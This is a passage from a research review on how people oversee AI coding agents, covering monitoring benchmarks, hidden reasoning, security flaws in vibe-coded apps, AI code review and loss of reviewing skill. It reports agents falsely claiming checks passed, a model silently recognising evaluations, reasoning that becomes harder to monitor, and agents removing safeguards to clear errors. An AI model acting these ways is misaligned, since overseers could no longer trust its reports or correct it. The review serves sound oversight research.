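A medium level of detail doesn't solve this, because a designer can't know in advance which step will need more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore kept all the detail and used the checklist to help people navigate it. That seems the most promising approach, but it works only if the checklist directs people to the right steps. People wrote the checklists in their studies, whereas in a product a model would have to write them for runs that nobody has read.

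### Can a model find the choices worth showing?

AgentMonBench, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, tests something close to this in software projects. It covers consequential choices that the agent made without consulting the user. A choice is consequential if it affects the task's goals, its constraints or the meaning of the result, even if the choice is reasonable. Routine steps don't count. The more serious choices break an explicit constraint, change what the task means, risk a lot of rework or would probably have changed the user's mind. For example, an agent might risk deleting saved data during a clean-up when the user wanted it kept.

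The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples. One part uses the documents with deleted requirements, and the monitor has to find what the code does that these documents don't mention. For another part, a model planted five changes per project, all of which contradicted the documentation but passed every existing test. In one case, the changed code scored answers by similarity of meaning, although the documentation required an exact match.

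The remaining part, which is the most relevant to traces, uses real sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A monitor, a model that reads the record on the user's behalf, is given everything up to just before the objection and must name the choice that most needed the user's confirmation, citing one or two entries as evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models. When the models read the raw record, their average scores for naming the right choice ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1, and they cited at least one of the right entries in 34% to 55% of sessions. Grouping each request with the actions and replies that followed helped most of the models, but the best scores rose only to 0.52 and 61%. Four models scored higher than this at describing the planted changes, with a best score of 0.73, and the other four scored lower. All eight were told that there were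 exactly five changes to find, which a monitor in real use wouldn't be.

Three models reading raw records cited the right evidence less often when the records were longer. On average, they did so in 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% of sessions in the longest third.

Some models raised many more false alarms than others. With the grouped record, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions that contained a choice worth showing and 84% of those that didn't, so users would learn to ignore its alerts. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. Its alerts were more reliable, but it missed nearly half of the sessions it should have flagged.

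Sun and colleagues also checked whether three of the models had missed choices because the evidence was missing from what they were given. The evidence was present in every failure from the real sessions and in roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the other two parts. A longer or more complete trace would therefore have fixed few of these misses. The models usually had the relevant entries but didn't recognise what they meant, much like the people who had the right screenshots and still accepted a wrong answer.

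These scores probably understate what monitors can do now, because the models ran with reasoning off or set low, and some of their makers have since released stronger models. The benchmark included no users, so it can't show whether people would make better decisions if they saw the alerts.

In a small demonstration of how such alerts might help, Sun and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex on five research tasks, once with a review system built around the grouped record and once without. In one task, Codex had to speed up an experiment and then check that a connection to an outside service still worked. Without the review, it reported that the check had passed, although the check could pass by reusing a stored response. With the review, Codex found that it had made no live request and reported the connection as unverified. Inaccurate self-reports like the first one are a common complaint in real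 coding sessions, but the demonstration shows only that a review can catch them, because it covered five chosen tasks with one run of each version.

### Does the written reasoning show why the agent acted?

Software can record which commands an agent ran without relying on the model's account of them, but it has no comparable record of why the model chose them. Many interfaces show the model's written reasoning, though the model can give a reason that had little to do with its choice or leave out one that mattered.

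The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns reasoning that traces leave out. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning that models do write may still be accurate, but an unremarkable trace is weaker evidence that the model left out nothing important.

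*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in testing before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Someone who read only the trace couldn't have known this, and might have assumed that Claude would behave as well in real use as it did in the test.

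They found these cases by turning the model's internal activity into text. Between reading words and producing them, a model works with long lists of numbers, called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in the brain. The method trains two copies of the model together:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
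2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

The descriptions can reveal, for example, that the model has inferred a user's occupation from context. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. A description could presumably contain a plausible but wrong detail if the rest is good enough to recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents using baseline methods.

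Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now prioritizes research that could help with safety within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team is having more success turning internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

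Even a reliable version might not help the music teacher much. It would give her more generated text to judge, when her most pressing questions are about what happened. If the app proposes a £300 refund and her rule allows £0, she can reject it whatever the agent's reasons were. The reasons matter more when she is deciding whether to trust the agent with its next task, and they matter a great deal to a developer who suspects that a model behaves well only when it classifies a situation as a test.

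### What a test of legibility should measure

A company that had tested the clickable checklist only for speed and satisfaction would probably have adopted it. A better test would use results the researchers know to be right or wrong, and would count the errors people found separately from the good results they rejected.

It would also compare confidence with accuracy. Participants could state how likely each result is to be correct, and about 80% of the results they rate at 80% should be correct. Even a seven-point rating is useful if researchers compare confidence in correct acceptances with confidence in mistaken ones. In the checklist study, that difference was 1.4 points with the ordinary trace and slightly below zero with the new design.

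People can reject a wrong answer by luck, so the test should include questions about the run, such as whether the agent found the child's ticket price or estimated it. Some runs should also contain a false entry, like the third item in the pizza order, because otherwise a display could score well by repeating the agent's account persuasively.

One group should see only the result and spend as long trying it out as others spend reading the trace. People who judge software by what it does would expect this group to find at least as many errors as the trace readers. None of the three Magentic-UI studies tested that.

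The test would also have to be much larger. If a new display raised the share of errors found from 54%, as in the checklist study, to 70%, researchers would need about 145 judgements of wrong results for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is six times as many as in that study, and they would need more if each person made several judgements. Some participants should be like the music teacher, who doesn't work at a technology company and has other things to do.

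## Can someone who does not read the code tell whether it is sound?

The music teacher can judge the booking app by using it, without reading the trace. Critics reply that an app can work all morning and still contain a fault that costs her money or exposes her pupils' details.

### Code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people build small features with a coding agent. All of them knew at least basic Python, the language the agent used. Each task asked for a single function, such as one that merges duplicate tags or orders a waiting list. Once the agent had written it, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code also had to pass checks that participants couldn't see. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

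Each participant did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one that passed the checks despite a defect, and one that visibly failed them. The order varied between participants. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were only slightly more confident.

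Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether participants had fixed a silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed one and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also a better guide than confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. Asking a product's users "how did you check this?" might therefore be more informative than asking "are you sure?"

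### A refund that goes missing

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's faulty version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, the results would look like this:

| What the tester enters | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
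|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of £30 | £30 | £30 |
| An approved charge of £30 and a cancelled charge of £20 | £30 | £30 |
| An approved charge of £30 and a refund of £30 | £0 | £30 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to "check" its code, may well turn up nothing. Even a careful participant who tested cancellations would see the right answer. To succeed by testing, a participant had to think to try a refund, know that the total should be zero, notice that it wasn't, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code closely could also reveal the problem.

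Nine of the 12 people assigned this defect fixed it, the best result of the six tasks, perhaps because the task mentioned refunds and so suggested the test. Only one in 12 fixed a function that was meant to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes. To find that fault, the tester had to try a class that started exactly when another ended.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

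| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a check aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
| Fixed it some other way | 2 |

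Most failures came from checks that had little to do with the task's requirements. This is encouraging for people who judge software by what it does, because people can learn to choose better examples. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were better chosen. By then they also knew from their results that working code could hide a fault, which the owner of a new app may not suspect.

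### Skill, and the effect of a recent failure

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The survey by Fawzy and colleagues also linked the ability to check code to programming experience.

The experiment doesn't show whether skilled programmers did better because they read the code or because they thought of better tests. Everyone in it could also read at least some code. The teacher might do worse than the beginners on these tasks, but she would have one advantage with her own app, since she wrote the refund rules and knows what each cancellation should cost.

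Participants seemed to relax quickly after a success. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure. If the drop is real, users of an agent that usually works may be least alert when a rare defect appears.

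### Who wrote the code in 18,000 real sessions

Short laboratory tasks can't show what happens in ordinary projects. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who used a tool to record their work with agents and published the logs. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The tool also records whether the agent or a person wrote each line.

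Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer committed (saved to the project's history). By this measure, vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

But this measures who wrote the code, so it doesn't show that nobody read it. A developer who reads every line and has the agent make ten corrections still counts as a vibe coder. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of turns, and did so about as often when vibe coding as in other sessions. This suggests many were paying attention, although someone who looks only at the running app can complain too. A model identified these objections, and its labels matched human judgement on 79% of test messages.

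| | A person wrote all committed code | Both wrote some | The agent wrote at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Security findings added per 1,000 committed lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Security findings removed per 1,000 committed lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

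Vibe-coded commits added about 3.8 times as many security findings per line as code that people wrote themselves. They also cost about three times as much per line as code that people and agents wrote together. The cost and time figures understate the cost and time of human-written code because they leave out the hours a developer spends typing outside the session.

The security figures come from Semgrep, a program that compares code with a list of risky patterns. Baumann and colleagues ran it before and after each commit and counted new matches in the files that had changed. A scanner like this can flag harmless code, and it can easily overlook a missing rule, such as one that lets only the teacher issue refunds. Two patterns account for 46% of the new matches. The more common one, at 33%, flags build scripts that refer to an outside component by a label its owner could later attach to different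 code. That is a real weakness, but the teacher learns little from it about whether her app handles bookings safely.

The overall rate, 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, is barely above the rate for human-written code. This implies that vibe-coded commits made up only a few per cent of the lines scanned, so a handful of careless projects could have considerably raised the rate for vibe-coded commits.

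Developers also chose when to let the agent write everything. They may do it mostly for new web apps, which have more places for security flaws, and write by hand in mature projects with strict rules. About 16% of the sessions came from the repository of the company that makes the recording tool, and sessions whose output the developer abandoned may never have reached the dataset. The comparison is a good reason to worry about vibe-coded software, but it can't show that the same developer would have produced safer code by reading more of it.

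### Security flaws in 200 live apps

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for flaws in apps that anyone could visit. They searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 repositories. After removing trivial projects, tutorials and the like, they kept those in which AI had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 apps. Of these, 984 were web apps with a working public site, and they picked 200 of those at random.

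Two agents audited every app, each using two different sets of security instructions. The four audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging the many duplicates and dropping flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125. Another agent then used harmless probes of the live site to check whether each flaw was real, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers separately examined each of these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. To test for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing the reports, and everything they found was already on the list.

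Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and the median affected app had six. The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws critical or high in severity. Three kinds were especially common:

- In 64% of the apps, the software failed to check whether a user was allowed to see or change something.
- In 54%, it could treat text from outside as instructions.
- In 51.5%, it didn't properly establish who the user was.

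If the booking app had the first of these flaws, one parent might be able to access another family's details. The teacher could use the app for months without noticing, because every page she opened would show her what she expected.

More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke an unstated security rule, such as the need to protect stored passwords. Another 8.4% appeared when the agent removed a visible error by weakening a safeguard. This is a problem for people who build by prompting, checking the preview and reporting what looks wrong, because when they complain that something is blocked, the agent can remove the safeguard blocking it and make the preview look better.

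Trying out the app would catch some security flaws. In one app, the sign-in code contained a note to add the password check later, but the agent never added it. Anyone who typed a wrong password would have got in and noticed the flaw.

Like Baumann and colleagues, Deng and colleagues measured who wrote the code, not who read it. They had no comparison group of human-written apps, and some of their 200 apps may be demonstrations that hold no real data. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how much risk vibe coding adds, though it does show that an app can be online and appear to work while having serious flaws. Zhao reports a similar gap between working and secure code in a benchmark of coding tasks. The agent that produced the most working solutions got 57% of tasks to work, but only 11.8% were both working and secure, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

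### Asking for safer code

People who don't read code can still change what they ask for. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each version of the request three times and recorded how often the flaw came back.

| Request or setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
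| Short, non-expert prompt with GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| The same, with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| The same prompt plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| The same prompt plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| The same prompt, with a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| A detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, while asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. The detailed technical prompt made the results much worse. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues think the agents followed the technical instructions literally and used less of their own judgement about security. The teacher should be wary of pasting in technical advice she doesn't understand. This concern doesn't apply to her own refund rules, which describe what should happen and leave the method to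 the agent.

The test counted only the original flaw, so a run that avoided it could have introduced another. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk but left the flaw in, often adding only a warning or a comment in the code, and someone who never opens the code would not see the comment.

### Can tests and other models do the reading?

Defenders reply that code needs review, but not necessarily by a person. Monperrus (2026) makes the boldest case for this in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that a person faced with hundreds of lines from an agent will approve them because they look right and the tests pass, so mandatory human review delays the work and gives only the appearance of safety. He would have an independent agent review each change and involve people only in high-risk decisions, new designs and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

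Monperrus concedes that a model may approve a change without indicating any uncertainty, and that it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code if both come from the same family. He suggests using several reviewers built on different models. His paper collects earlier evidence and doesn't report a new experiment.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent test. The researchers collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed in 98 open-source projects, traced each one to the change that introduced it, and had agents review that change without telling them it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the rest.

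The top five comments from Claude Opus 5 described 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but it missed about a fifth of those they had caught. Together, Opus 5 and the human reviewers would have found 82.1% of all the bugs.

These results are less reassuring for the teacher than for a software team. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The benchmark also didn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the teacher couldn't tell which were right.

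Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code and sometimes relied on what others had written about it. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. Yang and colleagues would let agents write and review software unsupervised only when changes are narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

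An earlier generation of reviewers did much worse. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench-v2* that the best of nine systems detected about a third of known defects. The age of the models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.2, may partly explain the gap, but the tests also differ. The small model GPT-5-mini found about 34% of the defects in their benchmark and about 44% in the one by Yang and colleagues, where reviewers could explore the whole project. A reviewer can also seem helpful while missing most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, yet it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

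A model probably should not be the only judge of its own work. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that had updated old code and accidentally changed what it did. When asked whether the new code behaved the same as the old, the models said yes in 83 of 262 such cases (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, but five others missed between 20% and 100%, and a user has no easy way to know which kind they are using.

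Having a second model review the work may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had produced the originals found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. This is weak evidence, because Song couldn't verify some of the session records and two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

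The study of live apps provides some of the strongest evidence for AI reviewers. AI audits found the flaws, and people only confirmed them. On a practice app with a long list of known flaws, the same method found 95.7% of them. So a separate audit by several models with security instructions seems far more effective than asking the agent that wrote the code to check it again. But only 56% of the 2,125 merged reports passed the later checks, the last of which required two people with security expertise.

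Testing tools could also help people who do not read the code. *FlowCheck* (Vir and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that lets people use an app's own screens to state where information should go. For example, the teacher might specify that a cancellation must appear in the pupil's booking history. The tool turns each statement into a fixed check of the code. In four apps, it flagged all 30 planted violations, with no false alarms. But it can check only what the user thinks to state, and most of the flaws in the live apps broke rules that nobody had stated.

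Patient testing can also get an app working. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), which seems to continue the school-trips case, describes rounds of testing and correction by one non-developer and one developer. The non-developer did about 80% of the work, and they ended with an app they considered free of bugs. In every round, Google's tool reported that its code was verified, even when the code still contained errors. Because a developer was involved, the case doesn't show what the non-developer could have done alone.

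On this evidence, the teacher can check her refund rules herself by testing each one with an example whose answer she knows, but she shouldn't judge the app's security that way. An audit by a different model would be a cheap first step, but she should still pay someone who understands security to examine the parts that handle logins, payments and pupils' details.

### Comparing readers with non-readers

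None of these studies took the same apps and compared owners who had somebody read the code with owners who didn't. A trial could do this with small apps that agents had built for real owners, half of them non-programmers. It would randomly assign each app to one of four forms of checking, all with the same budget:

- The owner tries out the app and asks for corrections.
- The owner does the same, with automatic tests based on their own rules and audits by two different models.
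- A programmer reads the code.
- A programmer reads the code with the help of the tests and audits.

The researchers would record who opened which files and for how long, so that "vibe coding" referred only to not reading the code. Afterwards, testers and security specialists who didn't know how each app had been checked would look for remaining defects. They would count wrong behaviour and security flaws separately, along with false alarms and new faults introduced by the corrections. The trial would need about 160 apps in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 30% of apps in one group and 45% in the other had a serious flaw.

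If owners with tests and AI audits had as few serious flaws in their apps as the programmers who read the code, there would be little reason to insist that someone read the code for apps of this size. If their apps worked as well as the programmers' but were less secure, owners could approve the features themselves and pay for a security review. If the programmers missed as many flaws as everyone else, the case for human reading would be weak, and the money would be better spent on testing. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial as models improve, because a gain of 24 percentage points in five months could change the result before they published it.

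## Does human control hold as agents run longer and in larger numbers?

Once the booking app is live, the music teacher may have one agent fixing the calendar, another writing reminder emails and a third working overnight on a page for her accounts. She can't watch them all. Anthropic thinks people in her position learn to supervise better by intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Mitchell and colleagues fear that people gradually lose control, because long use of agents weakens the attention and skill needed to intervene. Bainbridge described a similar problem among plant operators.

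Both sides agree that people approve fewer actions as they gain experience, but they disagree about whether anything adequate replaces those approvals.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the main evidence for the view that human control holds. It covers Claude Code from late 2025 to February 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with no manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

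The longest turns got longer too. In early autumn, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

Claude also stopped of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 stops of each kind, and these were the most common:

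| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply technical context | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
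| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

### Does interrupting mean watching?

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The table partly supports this, since users supplied a correction or missing context in about a third of interruptions. But users may also stop a slow agent only because they are impatient.

A simpler explanation, part of which Anthropic gives, could also account for the rise in interruptions. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, they can stop the agent mid-turn only by interrupting it. Interruptions could therefore rise while total corrections fall. Anthropic would have to count refusals and interruptions together to rule this out.

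Counting interruptions per turn may also hide a decline in how often users step in for the amount of work done. Suppose new users' turns average five actions and experienced users' turns average twelve. If new users interrupt 5% of their turns and experienced users interrupt 9%, the experienced users interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions, compared with once for new users.

People with few sessions probably differ from people with many as well. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. They may have interrupted often from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

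Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this as good news too, and it may well be. But if both more and fewer interventions can be good news, the count alone is little help in judging how well people supervise the agent. That requires a figure missing here, the share of the agent's serious mistakes that people stopped.

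### Longer runs in spring 2026

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions, reports a corresponding figure of 94 minutes for the longest turns in spring 2026. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 45 minutes because the users differ and Jellyfish's figure includes idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours largely because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

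Jellyfish Research also found that in 83% of the longest turns, people were active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. A turn is by definition a stretch between human inputs, so people will nearly always be active for a small share of a long one. This share doesn't measure whether anyone checked the result afterwards.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This is the best evidence that people still set the direction. However, the study excludes sessions that run without a person present, which matter most for this question. Anthropic says these sessions make up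 a substantial share of activity.

Users who knew the subject of the task did clearly better. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Expertise here means command of the problem, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts, and the teacher is an expert on refunds but a novice on databases.

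The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of expertise. A model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so it could have rated some users as novices because their sessions went badly. Still, if knowledge helps people direct agents, it matters whether people who rely on agents keep acquiring it.

### Learning while the AI writes the code

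In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 people who used Python at least weekly. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half had access to a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

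The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference Shen and Tamkin describe as 17%, or two grades. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and resolved them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes thinking about and writing their questions for the AI.

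Results within the AI group varied a lot:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
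| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious participants may have learned more whichever they chose. But the table suggests that the loss comes from handing over the thinking, and that a few questions afterwards might recover much of it.

A chat assistant leaves the user more to do than an agent does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. Those who pasted in the task text as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand least.

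The students then had to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started from a more complete game. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the agent group did worse. Most people in the teacher's position would accept this tradeoff, since a working app they can't extend by hand is better than no app. It is less acceptable for someone whose job is to catch the agent's errors.

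The loss also lasts beyond the session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students again after 48 hours and found the gap in retention unchanged. By then, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code, compared with 4% of the others.

These studies are about learning something new, and the longest lasted two days. They don't test whether people lose skills they already have, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that software research has not yet produced direct evidence of this. The case that agents push people out is therefore fairly strong for beginners but mostly conjecture for experts. However, firms rely on beginners becoming experts, so a firm could end up short of capable reviewers even if no individual's skills decline.

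### Three times as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

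| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The published shares imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

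The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Monperrus, who wants agents to do most code review, could fairly cite these results as a sign that the lost human review had been catching few problems.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. Someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change, so undetected defects don't affect the share of changes reversed. That share can also stay flat because the company merges many more easy changes. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies might have struggled more.

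In open-source projects, many pull requests made with AI also go without formal review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a second person. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the gap reflects who they are. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

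AI can help the remaining reviewers, and 79% of the developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used it to understand a change or guide their review. But the survey provides no evidence that this help removes the problem of review volume.

### One screen for many agents

Interfaces for running several agents mostly combine a few devices. A task board sorts jobs into columns such as "waiting", "running" and "ready for review". A status list gives each agent one line, and an alert notifies the user when an agent finishes, fails or needs an answer. Each agent can also get a separate working copy of the project (a Git worktree) so agents don't overwrite each other's files.

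Each device leaves something for the person to check. A job can appear under "ready for review" because the agent reported it finished, and agents often misreport their work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift towards evidence that the agent supplies, such as test results and screenshots. A board would be more useful if it showed that evidence next to the status.

Giving agents separate copies of the project stops them from overwriting each other's files, but not from making incompatible decisions. One of the teacher's agents might delete a cancelled lesson from the database, while another relies on lessons marked "cancelled" there to calculate the month's refunds. Both copies pass their own tests, and the fault appears only when somebody combines them.

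*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a free interface that shows agents as workers in a pixel-art office. Each has a desk, and agents on the same job can form a team and share files. Clicking a desk opens the agent's trace at several levels of detail, including a feed of its actions, a timeline of how it spent its time and a full technical log. The user can send a message that interrupts the current turn, or edit the task, which the agent rereads when the turn ends.

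The office also has an automated manager, a model that breaks a task into criteria, looks for evidence in the trace and files, and either marks the task as solved or sends the agent back with corrections.

In a study, eight people answered questions about finished runs in 90 seconds on average with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds in the standard dashboard for the same agents. They got 93% right with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. They had to find facts, such as which files the agent had produced, and were told where to look. The study is good evidence for faster lookup, but participants didn't have to judge whether a result was correct, and each trace came from a single agent, so they didn't have to keep track of several at once.

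The steering test used the automated manager instead of a person. Small models had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. When a small model left the job incomplete, a larger model audited its work and sent it back once.

| Size of the working model (parameters) | Complete before the audit | Complete after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
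| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

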